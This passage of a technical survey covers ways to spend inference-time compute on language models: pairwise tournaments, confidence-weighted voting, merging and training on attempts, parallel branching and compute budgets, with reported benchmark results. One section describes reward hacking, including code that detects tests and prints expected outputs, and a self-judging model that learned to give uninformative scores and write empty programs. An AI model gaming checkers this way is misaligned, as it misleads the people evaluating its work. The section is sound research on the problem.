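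Sixteen solutions make 120 possible pairs, so V1 compares only 16 to 48 of them. It first compares random pairs until every solution has had a minimum number of comparisons. It then pairs solutions that have similar scores so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. In each comparison the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. A solution's score is its share of wins, weighted by the difference in ratings, so a 10–2 win counts eight times as much as a 6–5 win.

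With 16 samples on CodeContests, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 66.1% with one-at-a-time scoring to 73.3%, and the accuracy of the small Qwen3 model from 39.4% to 46.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes per bug, then chose one by reading the bug report and the fixes, without running any code. The first fix was right for 26.3% of bugs, the one with the highest individual score for 28.3%, and the tournament winner for 33.3%. These tests don't include a simple majority vote for comparison, because programs rarely match word for word.

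Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, compared random pairs and ranked the samples with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each sample i gets a score s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)).

A sample that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of beating it. The software finds the scores that best fit all the results, so beating a strong sample counts for more than beating a weak one.

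On 192 hard programming problems, one attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 61% of the time. Using a tournament to choose from 20 attempts, with four comparisons per attempt, raised this to 72%. At least one of the 20 attempts was right on 83% of the problems, so the tournament recovered half of the available gain. The full system then rewrote the better attempts and repeated the process, which brought accuracy to 83%.

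The evidence favors comparing solutions in pairs over scoring them separately, but it isn't conclusive. On 500 pairs of solutions, Gemini's judgments were right 86% of the time when it compared the two and 59% when it scored them separately. On the 64 hardest problems, though, scoring each original sample 14 times gave 26% accuracy, slightly more than the 23% from the first tournament of paired comparisons. The tournament's main advantage there was that it needed only 40 comparisons per problem, while single scoring needed 280 calls. After both methods had revised their samples, the tournament reached 50% accuracy and single scoring 41%, although the tournament's samples were also slightly better.

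### Confidence and ranking features

The model's own probabilities can serve as a checker that takes little compute. Bahuguna found that entropy averaged over a whole sample failed as a warning sign. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how strongly the model favoured its leading choices at each token, and scores each sample by its least confident stretches or by its last 2,048 tokens. The method then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of samples and takes a vote weighted by confidence.

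With gpt-oss-120b and 512 samples per problem, the method's best result was on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. A single attempt scored 91.8%, a plain vote 97.0%, and a vote among the 10% of samples with the most confident endings 99.9%. The gain from filtering the samples was about one problem. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Across the four competitions tested with this model, it beat the plain vote by an average of 0.6 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to samples that are confident and wrong, and recommend keeping 90% of the samples as the safer setting.

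*Chronos* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed rules with a small network. The network learns from old competition problems which patterns of confidence over the last 2,048 tokens accompany correct answers. The table shows average results across two mathematics competitions and GPQA.

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 128 | Deep Think with Confidence | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
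| DeepSeek-1.5B | 19.4% | 29.4% | 34.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 64.9% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

The fourth column uses the older method's best setting on each test, which slightly overstates that method's performance. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also used 128 samples and found that rules of that kind gave nearly the same results as a plain vote. Althoubi also found no gain from weighting, but used only eight samples per question, which left little to filter. Confidence seems to help most when a small model generates many samples, and users of commercial models often can't see the probabilities.

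Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, don't need the probabilities. Their system, RISC, groups the samples by final answer and measures five features of each group:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any reasoning step strays from the rest of its chain
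- how many intermediate steps the chains in the group share

A small ranking model learns to combine the features by training on questions with known answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RISC needed only 18 samples to beat a 99-sample vote on PopQA, a test of obscure facts. When both used 99 samples, RISC's accuracy was higher than the vote's by a relative 6.8% on PopQA and 3.6% on the MATH-500 problems. A ranker trained on factual questions did much worse on mathematics, so it needs training examples of the kind of question it will be used on. Marina and colleagues report that RISC still falls far short of perfect selection.

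### Searching harder against an imperfect score

When the checker only accepts or rejects, and the system picks at random among the accepted samples, extra samples never lower accuracy on a question. They can lower it when the system returns the sample with the highest score. Suppose that 20% of samples are right, 79.5% are wrong and score lower than the right ones, and 0.5% are wrong but contain something that earns the top score, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. With N samples, the system is right when it draws at least one right sample and none of the top-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.995^N − 0.795^N.

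| Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 58.1% |
| 16 | 89.7% |
| 64 | 72.6% |
| 256 | 27.7% |

A checker that is fooled by one sample in 200 would be rated excellent in tests on single samples. With 16 samples, at least one deceptive sample turns up 8% of the time. With 256, one turns up 72% of the time, and the same checker always picks it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many samples tends to be one the checker has overrated. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the scores, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N, which they call the hacking threshold (17 in the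 example above).

Training a model against its own checker creates the same pressure. Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model learned to give every program a middling score, which was never very wrong but gave no useful information, until the researchers rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could also earn reward by writing empty programs, which were easy to judge correctly. The researchers stopped this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

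Zhou and colleagues may have seen a related effect on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Over two rounds of choosing and rewriting, the tournament winner's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while the accuracy of a plain vote over the same samples rose by 3.1 points. The losses were in the humanities and similar subjects, where the judge had no clear standard. But a fall of three or four questions could be chance.

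One remedy is to optimize less strongly for the checker's score. Soft best-of-N draws the returned sample at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ at 5, a sample that scores 1.0 is chosen over one that scores 0.8 about 73% of the time, and with λ at 20 about 98% of the time. A lower λ reduces the harm from wrong scores, but also the benefit from accurate ones. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing N from a Poisson distribution, which leaves one number to tune, and a procedure called HedgeTune that finds the best setting. HedgeTune needs examples for which both the checker's score and the true quality are known.

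Iyengar's method, SPLIT, also starts from labelled examples, using a small trial set with typically 8 to 64 samples per question. From these it estimates how often the model is right and how often the checker passes right and wrong answers. It uses those estimates to predict the accuracy of each set-up, including its number of samples, number of judges and checker strictness. On new questions, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best set-up in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using more judges, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The estimates hold only while the questions, model and checker stay similar to those in the trial, so a new model requires a new trial.

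## Merging several lines of reasoning into one answer

A vote counts final answers and a checker picks one of the existing attempts, so neither can use a correct step from an attempt whose final answer is wrong. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 7 but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 142 multiples of 7 and 47 multiples of 21, so the answer is 333 + 142 − 2 × 47 = 381. In this made-up example, three attempts each get one count wrong.

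| Attempt | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 7 | Multiples of 21 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 333 | 142 | 48 | 379 |
| B | 333 | 143 | 47 | 382 |
| C | 332 | 142 | 47 | 380 |

All three answers are wrong, so neither a vote nor a checker can return a correct one. But each count is right in two of the three attempts. A model that compared the attempts column by column could take the majority count for each and work out the correct answer, 381.

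Merging can help more when solutions are longer. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and its wrong answers rarely match. One attempt is right 10.7% of the time. With nine attempts, at least one is right 64% of the time, but at least two are right, which is enough to win a vote, only 25% of the time. Taking the majority result at every step would give the right answer 82% of the time, which is higher than the 64% chance that at least one attempt is right. Real attempts rarely match up step by step, because they take different routes, and a majority at each step doesn't help with steps that the model usually gets wrong.

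### Merging once

The simplest way to merge several attempts is to have a language model read them along with the question and write a new solution. Wang and colleagues describe several versions of this method in their survey of parallel reasoning. A2R uses a small model to write the attempts and a larger one to merge them, because accuracy depends mainly on the merging model. SSA and SEAT train a separate merging model with reinforcement learning, while GSR trains one model to both write and merge the attempts. AggLM trains its merging model on a mix of easy and hard problems so that it learns to recover correct answers that only a minority of the attempts reach.

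A single merge can improve accuracy without special training. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, had the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct merge four of its own attempts. Its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 56.5% on AIME 2025, but only from 49.6% to 51.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

Merging can make answers worse when the model doing it is weak. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell from 15.4% for single attempts to 14.3% after one merge and 11.5% after three. Merging did help stronger models in the same study. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a large reasoning model from 2025, it beat a majority vote on four mathematics competitions.

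A model may also make little use of the attempts it is given. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PaCoRe* that reasoning models tend to count the answers when they are short and easy to compare. On programming problems, where there is nothing to count, the models often ignored the other attempts and solved the problem from scratch. The researchers call this "reasoning solipsism", and it wastes the compute used to produce those attempts.

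### Merging in rounds

A single merge can use only as many attempts as the merger can read at once. Recursive Self-Aggregation, the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, gets around this by merging small groups many times:

1. The model writes 16 attempts.
2. The software draws 16 random groups of four attempts.
3. The model merges each group into a new solution, and these 16 solutions replace the old ones.
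4. The last two steps repeat, and the system returns a random solution from the final set.

After two rounds of merging, each solution draws on an average of about 11 of the 16 original attempts, although the model reads at most four at a time. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
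|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Ten rounds of revising one attempt | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| One merge of four attempts | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Vote over 160 attempts | 68.3% | 35.0% | not applicable | 48.2% |
| Ten rounds of merging | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

The vote and the repeated merging both used about 160 generated solutions, though the merger also had to read four solutions each time it wrote one. Merging beat the vote most clearly on HMMT, by 12.5 points. On AIME it gained about one and a half problems out of 30, and on the multiple-choice questions the vote was slightly ahead. With enough hardware, voting takes about as long as one chain of reasoning, while merging takes about as long as ten because its rounds run one after another.

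Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, also improved with the same settings. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, even though the merger received only summaries of the model's earlier reasoning.

Most of the improvement seems to come from right answers spreading. Over the rounds, the accuracy of the average solution approached the coverage of the 16 solutions (the share of problems that at least one of them gets right), which Venkatraman and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Starting with more attempts raises that limit, but reaching it then takes more rounds. Merging can also lose right answers. On LiveCodeBench, coverage fell by 6% to 8% over the rounds, so some problems were left with no correct program.

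Lengthening the input brings less and less benefit. The largest gain came from reading two attempts instead of one, and on most tests adding more than three helped little. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the model can't attend well to very long inputs.

PaCoRe shortens the inputs by passing only the brief conclusion at the end of each long reasoning chain to the next round. At its highest setting, the model makes 32 attempts, writes four new chains that each draw on all 32 conclusions, and then writes the answer in a last chain based on the four resulting conclusions. When Hu and colleagues passed on the full attempts instead, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

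The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to merge several conclusions into one answer. They gave it problems with 16 to 24 earlier conclusions and rewarded it only if its final answer was right. To stop it from learning to pick the most common conclusion, they chose mathematics problems on which at least 1 but fewer than 9 of 24 conclusions were right. The table compares the trained model with voting among answers from the model it started from. IMO-AnswerBench is a set of olympiad-level problems with short answers.

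| Method | Chains in a row | HMMT 2025 | Tokens per problem | IMO-AnswerBench | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 1 | 75.4% | 48,000 | 64.6% | 56,000 |
| Vote of 4 | 1 | 82.3% | 193,000 | 69.7% | 226,000 |
| Vote of 16 | 1 | 85.9% | 773,000 | 72.1% | 904,000 |
| Vote of 256 | 1 | 84.7% | 12.4 million | 73.0% | 14.5 million |
| PaCoRe, 4 attempts | 2 | 88.1% | 243,000 | 76.1% | 306,000 |
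| PaCoRe, 16 attempts | 2 | 92.9% | 869,000 | 77.3% | 1.1 million |
| PaCoRe, 32 attempts, then 4 | 3 | 94.5% | 1.8 million | 78.4% | 2.3 million |

With four attempts, PaCoRe did better than a vote over 256 attempts that used about 50 times as many tokens. Some of that gain may come from PaCoRe's extra training and not from merging, since the model used for the vote lacked that training. When Hu and colleagues trained another model on the same problems in the ordinary way, without merging, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 66.0% to 74.0%. Running the vote with the PaCoRe model would have separated the two effects.

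Hu and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat GPT-5, which scored 93.2% on HMMT. The margin was less than half a problem, and GPT-5 used about 16,000 tokens per problem, less than a hundredth of what the small model used. The same recipe also works with images. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way to compare several readings of an image before it answers.

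### Training the attempts and the merger together

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt for being right, can leave a model worse at merging attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, and after ten rounds of merging it did worse than the original model on four of five tests. When the training problems also included sets of four attempts to merge, the trained model beat the original on four of the five.

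One likely reason is that ordinary training makes attempts more alike. If the model learns one reliable approach and always uses it, four attempts give the merger little more information than one. Aggarwal and colleagues address this with ParaGator, which trains one model both to produce the attempts and to merge them. Training rewards merged answers only if they are right, and rewards the initial attempts for coverage.

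The coverage reward for an attempt is the chance that a random set of k attempts that includes it contains at least one right answer. For a right attempt this is 1. For a wrong attempt in a group of N, of which W are wrong, it is

1 − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take eight attempts, two of them right, and a k of 4. A wrong attempt then earns 1 − 10/35, or 0.71, where the ordinary reward would give it 0. If all eight are wrong, each earns 0 under both rewards. Wrong attempts therefore cost little when another attempt in the group succeeds, so there is less pressure on the model to use the same safe approach every time.

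The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests after different kinds of training, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | First attempt | Coverage over four first attempts | After one merge | After three merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Single attempts only | 24.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Merging only | 19.7% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
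| Both, with the ordinary reward | 24.9% | 33.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 34.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for first attempts. The coverage reward barely changed the accuracy of a single attempt, but it raised coverage by 4 points and accuracy after three merges by 6.5 points. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively. After merging, ParaGator scored 61.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary reward. On science questions it scored slightly lower, 58.1% compared with 58.7%.

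The sampling temperature has a similar but much weaker effect. With a reasoning version of the same model, raising the temperature of the first attempts from 0.6 to 1.0 left their accuracy at about 66% but increased coverage from 81.0% to 81.7% and accuracy after merging from 74.1% to 75.2%.

*SPIRAL* (2026) also trains the search and the merging together. With a majority vote, its model did no better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but with repeated merging it did substantially better. This kind of training therefore helps only in a system that merges.

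### Training briefly on the attempts

All these mergers read the attempts as text, but another method trains the attempts into the model's weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They start with a fresh adapter for each question and train it for a few steps to make the text of the attempts more probable. The model then answers with only the question in its input.

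Plain training on the attempts works poorly. With eight wrong attempts per problem, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 5.0% on AIME 2026. The researchers therefore first prepared the adapter on thousands of mathematics problems. For each one, they trained the adapter on the attempts, compared the model's answer with a solution by a much stronger model, and changed the adapter's starting values so that the same brief training would produce a better answer next time. After this preparation, the model scored 26.7%.

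The main experiment used groups of eight attempts from several models, with at most three correct attempts in each group. Averaged over ten tests, the adapter method scored 35.4%, and the best method that merged the attempts by reading them scored 25.8%. Voting scored about 23% with 8, 13 or 18 attempts. The comparison is unfair to voting because the researchers chose groups in which most attempts were wrong. An ordinary mix of questions would include many that a vote gets right.

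The brief training took 1.9 seconds and writing the answer took about 23, for a total of 25.2 seconds, compared with 25.9 for a reading merger with the same output limit. Including the eight attempts, the method used about 1.5 times as much compute as a vote of eight. It also needed more memory, peaking at 22.0 gigabytes compared with 15.7.

The study also tested how easily wrong answers mislead a merger. Wu and colleagues took groups in which four to seven of the eight attempts were right and swapped the final answers so that most attempts ended in a wrong one, but left the reasoning unchanged. A merger that followed the reasoning should have detected the mismatch, but the accuracy of the mergers that read the attempts fell by up to 52 points without training and by up to 64 points with reinforcement learning. The adapter method's accuracy fell by 5 to 17 points.

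The ordinary mergers apparently often chose an answer by counting how many attempts gave it. Their high scores when most attempts were right were therefore a poor predictor of their performance when most were wrong. PaCoRe's training filter is meant to prevent such counting, but the model has not been given the swapped-answer test.

### Answers that no attempt contained

In the counting example, merging produced an answer that was in none of the attempts. Showing that real mergers do this is hard, because a merger can also ignore the attempts and solve the problem from scratch. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail about 3% of the time. In those cases, a new attempt would still succeed 20% of the time without using anything from the 16 failed ones.

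In PaCoRe, Hu and colleagues measured how often the model gave a right answer after reading only wrong ones. The rate rose during training in both mathematics and programming, which they take as a sign that the model learned to rebuild solutions from faulty parts. But the training may also have made the model better at solving problems by itself, which would raise the rate too. Comparing this rate with the same model's success rate on fresh attempts would settle the question.

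Results on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, leave the same doubt. The starting model scored 0.0% with single attempts, while PaCoRe reached 2.3% at its highest setting. But a vote over four attempts by the starting model scored 0.3%, so that model occasionally produced a right answer, and the merger may only have picked out such answers.

Aggarwal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to PaCoRe's. When two untrained Qwen3 models merged their attempts over many rounds, accuracy never rose above the coverage of the first four attempts, and the researchers conclude that the models can't build a correct solution from incorrect ones. These averages don't establish that, because merging could solve a few problems that every attempt had missed while failing on more that some attempt had solved. In the table of training methods above, the model trained only in merging scored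 31.5%, above its four-attempt coverage of 27.4%. This doesn't prove that it solved problems every attempt had missed either, since it had 32 first attempts per problem, which together probably covered more problems than any four of them.

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who gave the adapter method groups of eight wrong attempts, then changed what the adapter trained on before the model answered.

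| What the adapter trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% |
| Eight copies of the question | 5.4% |
| Attempts at other problems | 4.0% |
| Each wrong attempt separately, then a vote over the eight answers | 11.7% |
| All eight wrong attempts together | 22.0% |

The model did best when it trained on all the wrong attempts at the same problem together, so those attempts must have contained useful information. Increasing the number of wrong attempts from two to 16 raised accuracy from 15.2% to 26.5% on three of the tests, while an untrained merger that read the attempts stayed between 3% and 6%.

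Two other results limit what this means in practice. The same 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.5% on the ten tests when it reasoned by itself for up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 23.6% for the adapter method with eight wrong attempts, so extra reasoning helped more than the failed attempts did. On GPQA, where the questions have four options, the adapter method scored 22.7% from all-wrong groups, which is no better than guessing.

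So a model can sometimes extract useful information from attempts that all failed, at least when the model is small and the attempts come from a mix of models. None of these studies shows that this works better than using the same compute for a fresh, longer attempt.

### Branching inside one chain

Some models learn to split their reasoning into parallel branches and rejoin them as they write. The branches may be subtasks, which are separate parts of a problem, such as two distances in a geometry proof. The solution needs all of them, and running them side by side mainly saves time. The branches may also be trials, which are rival approaches to the same problem. One success may be enough, so adding trials mainly gives the model more chances to find an approach that works.

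Earlier systems split the reasoning differently. ParaThinker writes several independent lines of thought about the whole question and combines them into one answer. Parallel-R1 starts extra threads at critical points in a chain of reasoning and merges them back into the main text. It learns this by imitation on easy mathematics problems, then by reinforcement learning on harder ones. Multiverse mostly splits a problem into subtasks and merges the results.

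Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, argue that this focus on subtasks misses most of the opportunity to run reasoning in parallel. They labelled the steps that could run in parallel in nine models' reasoning on the first 100 problems of two test sets, one of mathematics problems and the other Humanity's Last Exam. In DeepSeek-V4's reasoning, trials made up 58.1% of these steps on the mathematics set and 65.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. The share was higher on Humanity's Last Exam for all nine models, though the researchers could see only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

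Parason's model marks its branches with tags. An opening tag starts a parallel region, an outline lists the branches and labels each one as a subtask or a trial, and further tags enclose the text of each branch. The software that runs the model detects the tags, hands each branch to a separate worker and puts all the results back into the main chain, including those of failed trials. In one example, the model must make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. It splits the search into three parts, such as using 6 as a multiplier or dividing the product of 9 and 10, and tries several expressions in each. One of them is 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, which equals 24.

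The 8-billion-parameter model first learned the format from 964 reasoning chains that another model had marked up, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earned −1 and a right one about +1, with bonuses for putting text inside branches and for keeping the longest path short relative to the total. Some runs also penalized a long path. The longest path is the number of tokens the model has to write one after another, counting only the longest of any branches that run side by side, and it sets the minimum wait.

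The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the MATH-500 problems. Parason's training chains came from ThreadWeaver, an earlier branching system. The total token count is approximate because it is the longest path multiplied by the reported ratio of total tokens to longest path.

| System | Longest path | Total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse, 32 billion parameters | 10,300 | 11,900 | 63.8% |
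| ThreadWeaver, 8 billion | 13,300 | 15,700 | 77.6% |
| Parason, imitation only | 14,100 | 17,900 | 78.3% |
| Parason, bonus for trials | 15,700 | 26,800 | 80.4% |
| Parason, smaller bonus for trials and length penalty | 13,200 | 19,300 | 79.4% |

The speedup of about 1.7 times that Zhang and colleagues report for Parason is the ratio of total tokens to the longest path within the model's own output. The bonus for trials raised this ratio from 1.27 to 1.71 mostly by adding text. Total tokens grew by half, the longest path also grew, and accuracy rose by two points. With the smaller bonus and the length penalty, the longest path was about 6% shorter than after imitation alone. On the six hardest AIME 2024 problems, running the branches in parallel cut the average time to 487 seconds, from 716 seconds for the same text in sequence.

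The benefit is clearest when time is short. With the longest path capped at 2,048 tokens, the model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 after imitation alone and 34.7% after reinforcement learning with a large bonus for subtasks. At a cap of 24,576 tokens, the gap was 5.5 points. Reinforcement learning with a small bonus for subtasks produced no gain at the tightest cap.

These results don't show whether branching beats simpler methods, because the main comparisons include neither an ordinary chain from the same model nor a majority vote using the same number of tokens. Scores from other systems can't be used to answer this either, because the models differ too much. Parallel-R1, for instance, used a 4-billion-parameter model and scored about 19% on both AIME tests.

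In all these systems, a branch can't use another branch's findings until both have finished, so two branches may do the same work or follow the same mistake. *BatchParScale* (Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott, 2026) lets parallel streams read each other at a few fixed or learned positions while they run. This made the model better at predicting text. But when one stream held a fact that another needed to answer a question, accuracy was close to chance on most of the tests, although the same model could answer perfectly when one stream held all the information.

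## Dividing a compute budget

Longer reasoning, more samples and a larger model all draw on the same fixed compute budget, so using more for one leaves less for the others. The system's designers also have to decide whether to give every question an equal share.

### Longer or wider

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts, and a perfect checker picks out any right answer. At least one of two independent attempts succeeds 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the time, so doubling the length of one attempt is better only if it raises the success rate above 51%. On very hard problems, a second attempt almost doubles the success rate, so longer reasoning has to nearly double it to compete. Without a checker, even a small gain from longer reasoning makes it the better choice, because a vote between two samples is tied when they disagree.

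Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, measured the trade-off on AIME 2024 with the very small model Qwen3-0.6B. They recorded 128 attempts per problem, made the model answer at regular points in each, and calculated how accurate a vote would have been with different numbers and lengths of attempts. For a fixed total of between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, accuracy varied a lot with the split. Adding or lengthening attempts sometimes lowered accuracy.

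A system can also spend extra compute on revision, where the model reads its finished solution and writes another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares up to eight successive solutions with the same number of independent ones. In one version of the revision method, the model saw only its last solution, and in the other, all its earlier ones.

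Independent attempts did best on both mathematics and programming. On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a vote among the independent attempts chose the answer. The independent attempts' lead was largest with Qwen3-14B and another 14B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On 167 LiveCodeBench problems, the system returned the program that passed the most tests, using each problem's sample tests and up to 12 more written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the mathematics problems, asking a model to find and fix mistakes in its last solution worked worse than telling it "Please re-answer".

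This is surprising, because a model that can read its earlier work has more information than one starting afresh. Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the independent attempts had benefited from a vote or a checker. Taking the same vote over successive attempts did not raise their accuracy on AIME. On LiveCodeBench, picking the best program from each series narrowed the gap but did not close it. The choice helped because some series had started with a correct program and then broken it.

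Long inputs do not seem to explain the worse results. A model that saw only its last solution had about as short an input as one starting from scratch, and it still did worse. The researchers also put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.2% of single attempts right without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, a difference within the noise.

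The best-supported explanation was that models explore less when they can see earlier solutions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier programs, it wrote much less reasoning, averaging under 2,000 tokens by the later attempts. The solutions also became more alike. Gu and colleagues measured this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can score the similarity of two texts, up to a maximum of 1. All the scores are high because the solutions answer the same question.

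| Model and task | Independent attempts | Sees last solution | Sees all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |

One AIME problem asks for the last three digits of the number of ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The seventh and eighth solutions in a series by Qwen3-14B both assumed, in nearly the same words, that the sums are spread evenly over all remainders, which gives 3¹⁸ / 3⁷ = 3¹¹ = 177,147 and the answer 147. The right answer is 735. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so 7 in 27 of the sums are multiples of 9, while an even spread would give 3 in 27. A fresh attempt might have avoided this error, but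 a model tends to repeat its own confident argument when that argument is already in its context.

Gu and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-14B wrote a new solution, it attended to the matching places in its old ones. Researchers associate this pattern with copying, and it appeared whether the old solutions were right or wrong.

Better feedback can stop this repetition. When the researchers showed the models the errors from LiveCodeBench's hidden tests, revision did as well as independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. A programmer with a thorough test suite could give such feedback, but it isn't available for most questions.

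The study gave each method the same number of attempts. Because the later revisions contained so little reasoning, eight revisions used fewer tokens than eight independent attempts, so the gap between the methods may be smaller at equal compute. The study tested models from 2025. Its results concern rewriting finished solutions, so they don't show that a single chain of reasoning should be shorter.

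### A bigger model or more samples

The compute needed to write a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (weights) in the model, so a small model can make many attempts with the compute a large model uses for one. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that a smaller model with more inference-time compute can outperform a larger one. Roberts and colleagues extended this work by asking how developers should train a model if they know it will make many attempts.

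They use a simple estimate of about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a system can afford C operations per token of answer, counting all its samples together, a model with P parameters can make

N = C / (2P)

attempts. With C at two billion, a model with 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts and one with 901 million gets about one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For the same training compute, the smaller model can therefore read about 115 billion tokens and the larger one about 4.7 billion.

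Developers have often followed a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. The rule assumes only the quality of a single attempt matters. Roberts and colleagues compared more than 100 models, all with under a billion parameters, and found that small models trained on far more text did better when the budget for answering was fixed. The table shows four of their eight tests, with the number of attempts calculated from the formula. All the models had the same training compute.

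| Test | Small model | Coverage | Model trained by the usual rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 37 million, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455 million, 2 attempts | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37 million, 27 attempts | 57.9% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million, 12 attempts | 14.6% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 5.8% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 37 million, 27 attempts | 1.4% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 0.3% |

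With one attempt, coverage is the same as accuracy, so a user of the larger model gets 18.4% on simple reasoning. The small model reaches 57.9% accuracy only with a perfect checker. Its 27 attempts could reach that coverage even if each were right only about 3% of the time, and a plain vote over such attempts could be much less accurate than the larger model.

The advantage survived further training on question-and-answer examples, though it shrank on some tests. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the best small model scored 66.8% after this training, compared with 57.6% for the best model trained by the usual rule. It is unknown whether the advantage holds for models thousands of times larger. In the AIMO 3 competition, where the answer had to be chosen by vote, a smaller model solved fewer problems with 32 attempts than a larger one did with eight.

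### How many samples a question can use

Most systems that sample repeatedly give every question the same number of samples. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how much of this compute is useful. They ran four open models on seven test sets and chose among the samples with a vote, a reward model or a perfect checker, giving 84 settings. They generated 256 samples per question, then estimated accuracy with 1 to 128 samples by repeatedly drawing groups of each size.

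The best common budget is the smallest number of samples that gives the highest accuracy on the whole test when every question gets the same number. Each question also has its own best budget, the smallest number that gives the highest accuracy on that question. The best common budget was larger than the average question's best budget in 79 of the 84 settings, and at least twice as large in 78 of those 79. The other five settings all used the reward model.

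Wang and colleagues sorted questions by how accuracy changes as samples are added. The table shows the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with a majority vote on the MATH-500 problems.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Best number of samples, on average | Change in accuracy from 1 to 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 56% | 1 | 0 |
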